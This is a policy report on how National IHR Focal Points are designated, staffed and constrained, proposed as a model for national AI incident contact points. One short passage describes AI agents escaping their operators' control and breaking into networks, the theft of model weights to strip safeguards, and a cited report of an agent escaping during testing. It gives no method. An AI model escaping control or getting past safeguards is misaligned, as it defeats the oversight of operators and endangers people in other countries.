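# National IHR Focal Points as a model for national AI emergency contact points

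## What is a National IHR Focal Point, and why might AI need something like it?

A National IHR Focal Point is the government office in each country that the World Health Organization (WHO) must be able to reach at any hour about an outbreak or other health danger that could cross borders. IHR stands for the International Health Regulations, binding rules that WHO's member states revised in 2005 and that took effect in 2007. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the rules bind 196 states, known legally as States Parties, including all 194 WHO members. The focal point must be an office or centre, not an individual, according to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*.

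Each of WHO's six regional offices has a WHO contact point, a unit that must also be reachable at all times. Focal points and contact points exchange the messages that the IHR require. WHO also runs a password-protected website, the Event Information Site, where it posts alerts about acute health risks and the contact details of every focal point. An official in one country can therefore call another country's focal point without going through WHO.

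### From three diseases to any event

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the first International Health Regulations in 1969. They covered six diseases, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 narrowed them to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to the Pan American Health Organization's summary, *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Because the rules applied only to listed diseases, a government that found a new disease on its territory had no duty under the 1969 rules to report it.

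The Assembly called for a thorough revision in 1995. *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) attributes the push to outbreaks of pneumonic plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995. The revision took ten years, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often severe lung infection, emerged before it was finished.

On 11 February 2003 China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to WHO. It later acknowledged that the SARS outbreak had begun by 16 November 2002, almost three months earlier. Later in February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to residents and international travellers. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people in eight months, at an estimated cost of 30 to 100 billion US dollars, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced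 Lags in Global Outbreak*. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* recounts that China also obstructed the entry of WHO's assessment teams in early 2003.

The revision was already eight years old when SARS showed everyone, including heads of government, what the old rules failed to cover. The World Health Assembly adopted the new IHR unanimously on 23 May 2005. States now had to report any event that might become an international emergency, which could include a chemical accident as well as an infection. WHO gained the right to act on unofficial information, such as a press report, and to require an answer from the government concerned. Every state had to name a focal point to receive WHO's questions.

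### What a state owes WHO, and by when

Since no list can name a disease that nobody has met yet, the drafters put a decision chart at the centre of the new rules. This is Annex 2. Officials who learn of an event work through four questions:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

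If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. It must also notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild poliovirus or human influenza of a new subtype, whatever the answers. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, officials must always work through the chart, but they do not always have to notify WHO.

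Rodier and colleagues concede that the questions require some judgment. "Serious" has no numerical threshold. The question about travel and trade also creates a conflict, because the prospect of restrictions helps make an event reportable but is also a government's strongest reason not to report it.

Articles 6 to 10 specify what a state must tell WHO and how fast. The duties below come from the text that WHO sent governments with its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

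| Article | When it applies | What the state must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, notification | Annex 2 shows that an event at home may be an international emergency | Notify WHO through the focal point, then keep sending details such as laboratory results and case numbers | 24 hours after the state's assessment |
| 7, information-sharing | The state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event at home that may be an international emergency, whatever its origin | Give WHO all relevant public health information | As in Article 6 |
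| 8, consultation | An event does not require notification, often because officials know too little to complete the chart | Keep WHO advised and consult it on health measures (a "should", not a "shall") | "Timely", with no figure |
| 9, risks seen abroad | The state has evidence of a risk outside its territory, from imported or exported cases, disease carriers or contaminated goods | Inform WHO, as far as practicable | 24 hours after receiving the evidence |
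| 10, verification | WHO asks about an event that it has heard of from another source | Acknowledge or answer the request and send the information available | 24 hours, for both |

The 24-hour deadline for notification in Article 6 runs from the state's own assessment of the event, so a ministry that is still deciding has not yet missed it. Annex 1, which lists the capacities that every state must maintain, partly limits this delay by giving national officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report. Three days can still pass between a report's arrival at the ministry and a message to WHO without anyone breaking a rule, not counting the time the report took to reach the capital. A response to a verification request is harder to delay, because that deadline runs from WHO's request.

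When WHO learns of a possible emergency, it must offer to help the state assess it. If the state declines and the danger is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this provision. They took effect in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states, by WHO's count. The IHR contain no penalty for silence, and the closest thing to a sanction in these articles is the prospect that WHO will tell other states.

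Governments that report get some confidentiality in return. Under Article 11, WHO may use a notification to assess the event and to help, but it does not make the contents generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming international spread or its Director-General declaring a public health emergency of international concern ("international health emergency" for short).

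Article 12 governs that declaration. An international health emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. A notification means only that an event might qualify, and only the Director-General can decide whether it does. The Director-General must first consult the state where the event is happening. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must hear the views of an Emergency Committee of outside experts before deciding.

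A recent case gives an idea of the threshold. On 17 May 2026 the Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) reports that there were then eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in one Congolese province, and two confirmed cases, with no apparent link to each other, in Uganda's capital, Kampala. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening an Emergency Committee.

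### One message, step by step

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits seven patients with severe pneumonia in one week. Two of them are nurses, and the laboratory cannot find the cause. The hospital tells the city's health office, which passes the report to the health ministry.

The ministry's epidemiologists turn to Annex 2. Severe illness that has reached hospital staff looks serious, and an unidentified cause is unusual. Two yeses are enough, so they don't need to settle whether the disease will spread abroad. Had they been in doubt, they could have consulted the WHO contact point informally about whether to notify, which WHO's *Sharing International Health Regulations information* encourages states to do.

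WHO notes that the IHR do not require a focal point to assess events, although a state may give it that task. Here the ministry assesses the event and passes its conclusion to the focal point, whose staff notify the WHO contact point within 24 hours.

WHO replies by asking how many more people have fallen ill, what the laboratory has ruled out, and whether any of the patients had travelled or handled animals. The focal point's staff are unlikely to have the answers on file, so they ask the hospital for clinical details and the national laboratory for test results. They may also have to ask the port authority about recent arrivals and the agriculture ministry about sick poultry. They then combine the replies into one answer and send it to WHO on behalf of the state. When WHO sends advice back, they pass it on to the hospitals, ports and departments that need it.

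WHO can also start the exchange. If a local newspaper reports the cluster while the ministry is still assessing it, WHO sends a verification request, and the focal point has 24 hours to reply with whatever the government knows by then.

Real events are messier, partly because they can involve several countries. On 2 May 2026 the United Kingdom's focal point notified WHO of severe respiratory illness aboard a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the Atlantic. Two people had died and a third was critically ill. On the same day a laboratory in South Africa identified hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, in one patient, as WHO (2026) reported in its first bulletin on the outbreak. Passengers from 23 countries were on board at the time of the notification, according to WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship put the world’s health* (2026), and within days laboratories had confirmed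 cases in the Netherlands, South Africa and Switzerland. By 8 May WHO (2026) had counted eight confirmed or probable cases, three of them fatal. A standing list of phone numbers is meant for roughly this situation, in which the ship sailed under one country's flag, the diagnosis came from a second country and the notification came from a third.

A focal point therefore has two jobs, both assigned by Article 4 of the IHR. It sends urgent messages to WHO and answers WHO's questions on the state's behalf. It also collects information from the rest of the government and distributes what WHO sends back.

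SARS suggests that a focal point's work within its own country may matter more than its communication with WHO. According to the chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, Guangdong's provincial government told Beijing about the outbreak on 8 February 2003, twelve weeks after the first known case. Beijing reported it to WHO three days later. Some of the twelve-week delay was unavoidable, because nobody could have recognised a new disease on the day of the first case. But faster communication between Beijing and WHO would have saved at most three days. According to *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma*, federal states face a particular difficulty with domestic reporting because every level of government has duties to detect and report, but only the national government answers to WHO.

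### Why the model comes up for AI

Software can cross borders faster than a sick passenger, and an attack that begins on a server in one country can reach hospitals or power companies in ten others within hours. An affected government would need to know whom to call in the country where the AI system is running. That contact would have to be reachable at night, able to find out from the developer what is happening, and authorized to answer for the government. Gathering information and speaking for the government are the two jobs of a focal point. No international body yet fills WHO's role for AI, but China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which proposes such a channel, draws on public health, nuclear weapons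 and cyber security.

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an AI incident. A workable one, modelled on the IHR, is an event that has caused, or could soon cause, serious harm in more than one country because someone stole or misused an AI system or the system acted outside its operators' control.

One example is the theft of a leading model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and can try to remove its safeguards. The harm may come months later, in a country that had no part in the theft. Another example is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, breaking into networks in several countries, either on a criminal's instructions or after escaping its operators' control. A milder incident of this kind may already have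 happened. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a report that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The words "could soon cause" extend the definition to a theft that nobody has yet exploited, much as Annex 2 covers outbreaks that might become emergencies. A chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice falls outside the definition. That may be serious for the patient and the national regulator, but foreign governments don't need to be told about it urgently.

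## How were focal points designated and staffed?

The IHR deal with focal points mainly in the four paragraphs of Article 4. The first requires each state to "designate or establish" a focal point and to name the authorities that will carry out health measures at home. The second and third set out the focal point's two jobs and require both the focal point and WHO to stay reachable. The fourth requires each state to send WHO its focal point's contact details, keep them current and confirm them every year.

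The words "designate or establish" in Article 4 let a government give the role to an existing office. The article sets no budget or minimum number of staff, and it doesn't specify a ministry or a rank for the person in charge. It also gives the focal point no explicit power to demand information from other departments or to write to WHO without permission.

### What WHO advised governments to set up

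WHO issued its *National IHR Focal Point Guide* in 2006, a year before the regulations took effect. According to the guide, a focal point must be an office because no single person can be reachable at every hour of the year. The office could be small. WHO had in mind something like "a designated government position supported by a functional structure", which in practice means one post with enough colleagues to cover nights and absences.

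Each focal point office needed a direct telephone or fax line and an institutional email address, preferably one that showed its connection with the IHR. WHO told governments not to use private email addresses. Messages to an official's personal account may go unread after that official changes jobs, but the office keeps access to a shared mailbox.

WHO treats only the requirements of Article 4 as mandatory, namely staying reachable and doing the two jobs. Urgent messages to WHO include outbreak alerts, answers to verification requests, and consultations with the Director-General on whether to declare or end an international health emergency. They can also concern chemical and radiological events, so a focal point in a health ministry needs contacts among the officials who handle industrial accidents and radiation.

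An appendix lists twelve further tasks that a state may give to its focal point or to someone else. Some are technical, such as assessing risks jointly with WHO or analysing reports from food safety and emergency services. Others are more administrative, such as reporting on progress under the IHR or helping a visiting team of foreign experts get permits. If a state doesn't give a task to its focal point, WHO asks only that the state decide who will do it.

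Advising senior officials on notifications, one of the twelve tasks, became more important than its place in an appendix suggests. WHO notes there that focal points "will require procedures for obtaining official clearance" within the IHR's time limits. WHO therefore assumed, before the rules took effect, that a focal point would need clearance, meaning approval from other officials, before it could send a notification.

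WHO let each state decide where in government to place its focal point and how to structure it. It advised governments to consider what legal and administrative powers the office would need, and to give it clear links to national emergency committees inside and outside the health sector. On its current web page on focal points, WHO also recommends writing their functions into national law, while acknowledging that the IHR do not explicitly require this.

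To designate a focal point, the health ministry, in coordination with the foreign ministry, sends a single letter to WHO's Director-General. The letter gives the institution's name and address and the names, telephone numbers and email addresses of the responsible individuals. The government writes again if any of these details change. Under the 2006 guide, WHO sends a reminder every January and states confirm their details by 1 March. The web page now gives the deadline as 31 March.

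That page still directs governments to the original guide, though WHO says there that it expects to revise it using a global study of focal points' experiences and needs. Until then, governments are working from advice that assumes focal points use a fax machine and predates the 2024 amendments, including the new requirement for a National IHR Authority to coordinate how each state carries out the rules.

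### Nearly every state complied, on paper

By 1 November 2007, less than five months after the IHR took effect, 183 states had designated a focal point, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2008). The rules bound 192 WHO members at the time. By July 2012, only one state had not designated a focal point, according to Hardiman's *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012).

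By the same date in November 2007, only 74 states had assessed whether their surveillance and response systems met the IHR's minimum requirements. The other states were not late, since the rules allowed two years for this, but the slower progress suggests that designating a focal point took much less work.

The first evidence of the arrangements behind these designations came from a questionnaire that WHO sent to governments in February 2008, which 144 states answered. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2009) reports that 97% of them gave full contact details and 89% said they had some means of covering urgent messages around the clock. About 83% said they had set up channels between the focal point and other national authorities, most often the agriculture ministry.

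Those are good numbers for an eight-month-old system, but nobody checked the answers, and about 50 states did not reply. About 16 of the states that replied did not report a way to cover urgent messages around the clock, which is the only thing the definition of a focal point requires.

WHO staff reviewed 684 health events recorded between mid-June 2007 and the end of 2008 to identify who had first told WHO about each one. Focal points were first in 133 cases (19%) and other official sources in 64 (9%). WHO concluded that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Only 14 of the 133 focal point reports were classed as notifications, though that figure may be too low because 95 of the reports had no type recorded. WHO also warned that it had built the database to manage events, not to study how states used the rules.

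In 2012, Hardiman listed several familiar problems with the focal points. Some contact details did not work in urgent cases. Some focal points told WHO that they had no procedures yet for nights and weekends, and answers to WHO's questions often came late. Staff generally knew how to assess an event under the IHR, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Hardiman partly blamed a lack of authority. Some focal points could not approve a message themselves and had to wait for someone who could. They also lacked the standing to bring other ministries to a meeting.

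Poorer regions had more basic problems. WHO (2012) found that most focal points in its African region lacked the means to communicate regularly with the relevant parts of their own governments.

Thirteen years later, the complaints had barely changed. In December 2025, Resolve to Save Lives (2025), a non-profit that works on epidemic preparedness, wrote that nearly all states had designated focal points, but that these offices still struggled to work with other sectors, access information systems and obtain enough domestic authority to report events.

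Focal points have to keep updating their contact details because their staff change. WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of focal points in 2017, but it estimates turnover among the primary responsible staff at about 20% a year. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reports that 99 focal points, or half of them, updated their details in 2023. Some of the others may have had nothing to change. At 20% turnover a year, an uncorrected directory would be wrong for more than half of all countries after four years, assuming that departures are spread evenly.

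WHO now says that designation alone is worth little. Its *IHR Coordination, National IHR Focal Point Functions and Advocacy* sets out five levels of capacity. The lowest, "no capacity", includes countries with no focal point and countries whose focal point "consists of one individual" without the authority and resources to do the job. To reach the second level, a country needs an office, written terms of reference, an up-to-date contact directory, tested procedures and staff training. The third level also requires legal authority and regular reviews of staffing and funding.

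### The United Kingdom, Canada and two small states

The United Kingdom has a single focal point for its four nations, each of which has its own public health body. The UK government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gave the role to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the national body for health threats. UKHSA also covers the Overseas Territories, such as Bermuda and the Falkland Islands, and the Crown Dependencies, such as Jersey. Under the UK's *National Focal Point communications protocol* (2025), no other body in any of these places should write to WHO directly on focal point matters.

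Inside UKHSA, a team that also handles travel health does the focal point's work, overseen by the agency's Chief Medical Advisor. Its telephone line and shared mailbox are open at all hours. Anyone with urgent news should telephone first and then send the details in writing.

If a Scottish hospital finds something alarming, Scotland's public health agency discusses it with the focal point. UKHSA leads the assessment but must work with the Scottish authorities, because they know the local facts. If they conclude that the event is notifiable, the focal point drafts a written notification with its reasons. The Department of Health and Social Care, the health ministry in London, must then approve it before the usual 24-hour deadline. For a confirmed case of a disease that states must always notify, such as smallpox, the 24 hours run from confirmation.

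The UK focal point needs the ministry's approval even to tell WHO informally about an event that does not require notification. If WHO asks about a report that turns out to be unverifiable or not serious enough to notify, the focal point tells WHO and informs the ministry. The protocol does not mention prior approval for these replies, so the focal point may not need it.

None of this shows how fast the ministry signs in practice, but the protocol is public and specifies in advance who calls whom.

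Canada designated the Public Health Agency of Canada as its focal point in 2005, two years before the rules took effect. According to the agency's *Canada's International Health Regulations*, the focal point supports communication between Canadian public health authorities, WHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas and other countries. It also advises and trains others on the IHR and supports capacity building abroad. The same agency coordinates Canada's overall implementation of the rules.

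Like other federations, Canada depends on lower levels of government for information, because the provinces and territories run most health services and usually learn of an outbreak first. The Public Health Agency of Canada's public description of the focal point is much shorter than the UK protocol and does not set out what the provinces must send or who approves a message to WHO. The agency says it tests and strengthens the focal point through exercises and real events, which should expose gaps between the federal government and the provinces, but the description includes no results.

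Both countries put the focal point inside a national public health agency, so the people who write to WHO work alongside the epidemiologists who can tell them whether an event is serious. A disadvantage, at least in the UK, is that the agency has the expertise but a separate ministry makes the final decision.

Focal points in small and poor countries work on a smaller scale. WHO's contact list for South-East Asia, *National IHR Focal Point* (2026), covers ten countries, from India to the Maldives. Bhutan, which has fewer than a million people, lists one primary contact and four secondary ones, drawn from emergency medicine, the national disease control centre and the public health department. All five have government email addresses, but the entry gives no shared mailbox, so a sender has to choose one person or write to all of them.

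Timor-Leste lists one person as its focal point, the national director of disease prevention and control, with one mobile number and one Gmail address. One advantage is that the person who answers the phone also runs disease control and can probably say what is going on. But the entry lists no deputy. If the director is ill or on a flight, the only other contact listed for the country is a medical officer at WHO's local office, who cannot speak for the government. More people may well work with the director, and a contact list is poor evidence of how an office runs, but a foreign official calling at night would have to rely on it.

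Seven of the ten countries on the list, including large ones like India and Thailand, give at least one email address with a commercial provider such as Gmail, Yahoo or Hotmail. Myanmar and Timor-Leste give only such addresses. WHO advised against the practice twenty years ago but still publishes the addresses.

### How an office stays open at night

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, wrote a template manual for running a focal point, *Standard Operating Procedures* (2017). Each country fills in its own job titles, telephone numbers and deadlines. The details below are PAHO's suggestions, which countries are free to change.

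Three layers of people make up the focal point. A senior official, perhaps the chief medical officer, can approve messages on the government's behalf. A coordinator runs the office from day to day. Each has a named alternate. A committee drawn from other departments and the private sector supplies expertise when an event needs it.

Outside working hours, a staff member serves as duty officer, on call to receive messages and start acting on them. In PAHO's example, each turn lasts two weeks, starting and ending at 08:00 on a Monday. Turns may be longer around holidays and shorter during an emergency. An officer who cannot finish a turn must tell the coordinator at once so somebody else can take over.

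WHO calls the duty officer's work mobile first, then the coordinator's, then the senior official's. Email goes to a shared mailbox, which the duty officer monitors day and night. The coordinator tracks how long replies take.

The template also contains a directory with space for the office, mobile and home numbers of the focal point, key ministry staff, committee members and duty officers. A separate table lists the departments likely to notice each type of event first, since duty officers could not be expected to know this for events outside their usual work. For a radiological accident, these departments include civil defence and the country's liaison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. For a disease that passes between animals and people, they include the veterinary service.

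Once the relevant unit has assessed an event as notifiable, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty officer or the coordinator fills in a standard notification form.
2. The senior official, or a deputy, reviews and approves it.
3. A senior official briefs the health minister, within four hours in PAHO's example.
4. The duty officer or coordinator emails the notification to the WHO contact point and alerts WHO's country office at the same time.

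PAHO also has ready-made forms for other messages, including replies to verification requests and direct messages to another country's focal point. It recommends that the office log every event it assesses under Annex 2, recording when the event began, when officials detected it, when they assessed it, which criteria it met, whether they told WHO, and why. If the office records its reasons, a later inquiry can see why it chose not to report an event without having to rely on officials' memories.

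A manual like this is out of date once the telephone numbers in it change. PAHO suggests reviewing the text every two years or so, testing the duty system every three months and running internal communication tests at least monthly. WHO's regional office also runs its own tests twice a year, in which the duty officer should answer an email within two hours.

A fifth of the responsible officials leave every year, and their replacements need training. Around 2011 WHO piloted a five-month course with universities in South Africa, the United States and Switzerland and a French training institute. According to Hardiman, it took 210 hours, including 12 weeks of distance learning and a two-week session in person. Eighty-nine people from 57 countries attended. They rated it well and particularly valued meeting their counterparts, but the course ran only in English and reached, on average, fewer than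 two people per participating country. With so many officials leaving each year, a course of that length could hardly have trained replacements everywhere.

WHO has since put shorter material online, including practice cases in which staff decide whether an event is notifiable and then compare their answers with those of an expert panel. PAHO and the focal points of Canada, Dominica, Mexico and the United States tried another approach. PAHO's *Multilateral National International Health Regulations Focal Point Strengthening Workshop Toolkit* (2017) outlines a five-day visit in which working-level staff from several focal points help a host country's team write or revise its procedures. PAHO stresses that the visit is not an assessment, presumably because hosts are more open about problems such as a rota that isn't working when they are not being judged.

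### How many people it takes

The number of staff a focal point needs depends mostly on whether someone has to work at a desk all night. The following figures are illustrative.

A desk staffed around the clock must be covered for 168 hours a week. If each employee works 40 hours a week and is never away, the desk needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If each employee is instead away for nine weeks a year (six for annual leave and public holidays, two for sickness and one for training), they work 43 weeks, or 1,720 hours. The desk must be covered for 168 × 52 = 8,736 hours a year, so it needs 8,736 ÷ 1,720, or about 5.1 people. If each eight-hour shift also overlaps with the next by half an hour for handover, the figure rises to about 5.4.

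Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes five and a half salaries. That person can answer a call from WHO at 03:00, but may still have to wake an epidemiologist to interpret the information and a senior official to approve a reply.

An on-call rota needs far fewer staff than a round-the-clock office. The office works its normal 40 hours a week, and for the other 128 one official carries the duty phone and can sleep. With PAHO's two-week turns, five officials would each be on duty for about ten weeks a year, three for about 17, and a single official for all 52.

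| | Desk staffed at all hours | On-call rota |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 5.1 to 5.4 full-time posts for one seat | Three to five officials who have other work during the day |
| Who answers at 03:00 | Whoever is on shift | The duty officer, then the coordinator, then the senior official |
| Likely delay | Minutes | Minutes if the first call wakes someone, perhaps hours if it does not |
| Main weakness | High cost for nights on which little happens | Dead batteries, missed calls and tired staff |

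Judging by the volume of work, an on-call rota suits most focal points better than a night shift, whose staff would seldom receive a call. The 684 events in WHO's early review amount to three or four per state over eighteen months, or about one every five months. This average hides large differences between countries, and one serious outbreak can keep an office busy for weeks.

The IHR's deadlines also allow duty officers to sleep while on call. An officer who receives a verification request at 03:00 can acknowledge it immediately, start telephoning hospitals at 08:00 and still have 19 hours to send WHO what the government knows. An AI incident contact office would need as many people as a focal point to staff a desk around the clock, but it could use an on-call rota instead only if its incidents allowed a similar delay.

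Some governments can use another service's night staff to cover their focal point. WHO reported in 2008 that many states were setting up or strengthening emergency operations centres, partly to give alert and response staff a single place to work. Where such a centre is already staffed at night, its operator can take the call and wake the focal point's duty officer at little extra cost.

A country like Timor-Leste may not be able to afford five extra posts, but adding two trained deputies to a rota would cost much less. Bhutan already lists five contacts, which is enough for a rota if they take turns. Under either arrangement, the official who grants clearance must also be reachable, so PAHO's template gives that official a deputy and includes the official's mobile number on the call list.

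## What do the people who run focal points say holds them back?

In October and November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers working for WHO asked all 196 focal points how well they could do their jobs (Packer, Halabi et al., 2021, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*). Most respondents said they knew the rules. They complained mainly about the rest of their own governments and about what WHO might do with the information they sent.

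On WHO's podcast *Make Me Smarter on IHR*, two of the researchers, Kumanan Wilson and Sam Halabi, explained that the team first invited 40 focal points to interviews and spoke for an hour each with 25 of them, from all six WHO regions. The team used themes from the interviews to write an online questionnaire of 56 questions in six languages. Each focal point chose one staff member to reply on its behalf, though colleagues could answer together. The team received 121 replies, a 62% response rate, and 105 of them were complete.

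The 75 focal points that did not reply may well be weaker than those that did. Wilson said on WHO's podcast that some regions were harder to get answers from, and thought this was largely because an official running a focal point alone has little time. The respondents' length of service also suggests a skewed sample. Nearly 10% had been in the office for less than a year, and 59% for five years or more. If about 20% of the responsible staff leave each year, as WHO estimates, roughly a fifth of respondents should have been in their first year. Either focal points with settled staff were more likely to reply, or many offices gave the questionnaire to their most experienced colleague.

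### Some offices are one person with a phone

Of the focal points that replied, 79% are in the health ministry. The rest are in closely related ministries, such as social affairs, or in national public health institutes.

Over 10% of the 121 respondents, or about a dozen, said their country had no system for keeping the focal point reachable at all times. The share was about 11% in WHO's 2008 questionnaire, so it seems hardly to have changed in eleven years, though the two groups of respondents were not identical. The missing replies also make the figure very uncertain. The share for all 196 states would be about 6% if every office that did not reply had a working system, and about 44% if none did.

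WHO's own exercises in the Western Pacific give a better impression. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports that on average 99% of the region's focal points were accessible by email during annual tests. But a focal point that answers during an exercise may still have nobody on duty most nights.

About 17% of respondents said they lacked adequate information technology for their communications. Resources vary widely between countries. Wilson told WHO that rich countries often have whole departments for the IHR, while in some poorer ones a single person is the focal point. If that person is away for a few days, the stand-in may know almost nothing about the job. Halabi recalled very poor countries where the focal point might in practice be a shared mobile phone.

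South Sudan's designated focal point, the health ministry's directorate for international health, was near the bottom of this range. It had too few staff and no official email address or telephone line for the work, according to *Integrated disease surveillance and response in humanitarian context*. South Sudan still notified WHO of a yellow fever outbreak and of measles outbreaks in 20 counties in 2019. A badly equipped office can evidently report outbreaks, but we can't tell from these notifications how long it took.

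### Most staff know what to report

In the 2019 survey, 93% of respondents said they were mostly or entirely familiar with a focal point's mandatory duties. Only 4% did not know how to reach their WHO contact point, and 96% thought they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with it.

People tend to be generous when they grade themselves, but there is a harder test of this claim. Between November 2009 and January 2010, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, gave ten invented events to 142 focal points and asked which ones a state would have to notify under Annex 2. One was a cluster of pneumonia with deaths among health workers. Another was drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic. Seven outside experts judged the same events. For the five that the experts considered notifiable, a median of 82% of focal points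 agreed. For the four that the experts thought a state need not notify, only about half of the focal points agreed, so their mistakes were mostly in the direction of reporting too much. (The experts could not agree about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.)

This result casts some doubt on one explanation of why WHO receives so few notifications. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of focal points about the Annex 2 decision chart from the same period, which received 133 replies. About 95% said the chart was always or usually useful in deciding whether to notify, and 89% considered the 24-hour deadline reasonable. Anema and colleagues therefore wondered whether the chart's vague wording might let governments decide against reporting.

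Vague wording can't fully explain under-reporting, because focal points using the same wording reported too readily when the events were invented. Haustein and colleagues instead suspected obstacles within countries, such as weak disease surveillance, poor circulation of information, and political and economic considerations. They also acknowledged that respondents may have thought an unnecessary notification looked better than a missed one. Even so, if an official can recognise a notifiable event on paper but doesn't report a similar one in practice, more training on Annex 2 probably won't solve the problem.

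Nearly everyone claimed to know the job, but 53% of respondents in 2019 said that uncertainty over how to report an event affected how promptly they notified WHO. Wilson described this on the podcast as a gap between knowing the duty and being able to carry it out. A plausible reading is that staff know the rule and WHO's telephone number but are less sure about the steps in between, such as how complete the information must be or who in the government has to approve it.

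Unfamiliar kinds of event add to the uncertainty. Staff found WHO's general guidance less useful for chemical, radiation and nuclear events, and some felt it neglected these events in favour of infectious disease. These findings come from *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021), which summarises both the interviews and the survey.

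### Other ministries hold the information and the veto

Only 55% of respondents in 2019 believed that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to contact the focal point. More than 10% said there were no procedures for communicating with those ministries in good time. Nearly 10% lacked access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed, including senior management.

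Anema and colleagues had earlier asked focal points which government agencies sent them surveillance data to assess. The differences were large:

| Agency | Focal points receiving its data, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|
| Health | 95.5% |
| Agriculture | 57.9% |
| Environment | 33.8% |
| National security | 16.5% |
| Transport | 12.8% |
| Energy | 6.0% |

Almost 95% of responding focal points could get data on a new subtype of human influenza, but only 29% could get data on a radiation leak. Even staff who know Annex 2 well cannot notify WHO about an accident at a power plant if the energy ministry never tells them about it. These figures are more than fifteen years old, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

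Some focal points need permission from other ministries as well as information. Over 35% of respondents in 2019 said that officials in other ministries or agencies must clear their notifications to WHO. The share rises to about 41% if we exclude the 15% of respondents who had never reported an event and did not say whether they would need clearance. Even 41% is probably too low, because the question covered only other ministries and agencies. A focal point that needs approval only from its own health minister could truthfully answer no.

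A decade earlier, 40% of the focal points surveyed by Anema and colleagues needed clearance from two or three people or offices. Interviewees in that study said delays were inevitable because senior officials had to approve notifications. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to show a trend, but there is no sign that the problem was going away.

Wilson and colleagues describe two reviews that a notification may have to pass. Other ministries may check whether the information and documents are accurate, and other departments may consider how the notification could harm the country. The accuracy check can catch mistakes, though WHO accepts incomplete information and expects updates later. The assessment of harm is more troubling because it gives trade and tourism officials a chance to delay a notification. Many of the officials who must approve notifications are also unfamiliar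 with the IHR, so a focal point may have to explain the rules to them as the deadline approaches.

### What staff fear will happen after they report

Packer and colleagues asked respondents how much each of eleven factors affected their timely notification of an event. The table shows ten of these factors. The shares add up to far more than 100% because respondents rated each factor separately.

| Factor | Respondents affected | What it mainly concerns |
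|---|---|---|
| How WHO will use the information, for example by passing it to other countries | 53% | Trust in WHO |
| Uncertainty over how to report | 53% | Knowledge |
| Confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% | Trust in WHO |
| The focal point's lack of authority to notify | 41% | Law |
| Political challenges | 41% | Domestic politics |
| Damage to the country's public image | 40% | Reputation |
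| Too little funding | 34% | Resources |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% | Money |
| Too few staff | 31% | Resources |
| Weak surveillance and detection | 31% | Resources |

Lack of authority is the only clearly legal problem in the table, and a government could in principle fix it alone by passing a law or issuing a decree. No domestic law can remove the fear of losing tourism and trade, because those losses depend on how other countries react.

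The worries about WHO are harder to classify. Article 11 allows WHO to pass a notification on to other states under certain conditions, so staff are right that this can happen. But they presumably mind because of how foreign governments, airlines and journalists would react. Some of the distrust of WHO is therefore probably fear of economic damage. Officials may also be more comfortable expressing concern about WHO's handling of information than admitting that their government puts tourism income first.

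Packer and colleagues disclose that WHO paid for their study, that one of them works in WHO's IHR secretariat, and that several others had advised WHO. WHO staff commented on the draft questionnaire, and its regional offices told focal points to expect the invitation. The survey was anonymous, and Packer and colleagues say that the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute completed it independently. Respondents still had some reason to be polite about WHO, which makes it more striking that a worry about WHO tied for first place. They also had every reason to appear compliant, so their answers about their own conduct are less convincing.

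Among respondents who had notified WHO of at least one event, 70% said WHO's support had been mostly or completely adequate the last time they did so. The other 30% were unsure or less satisfied, which is a lot if that support is meant to make up for the risk of bad publicity from reporting.

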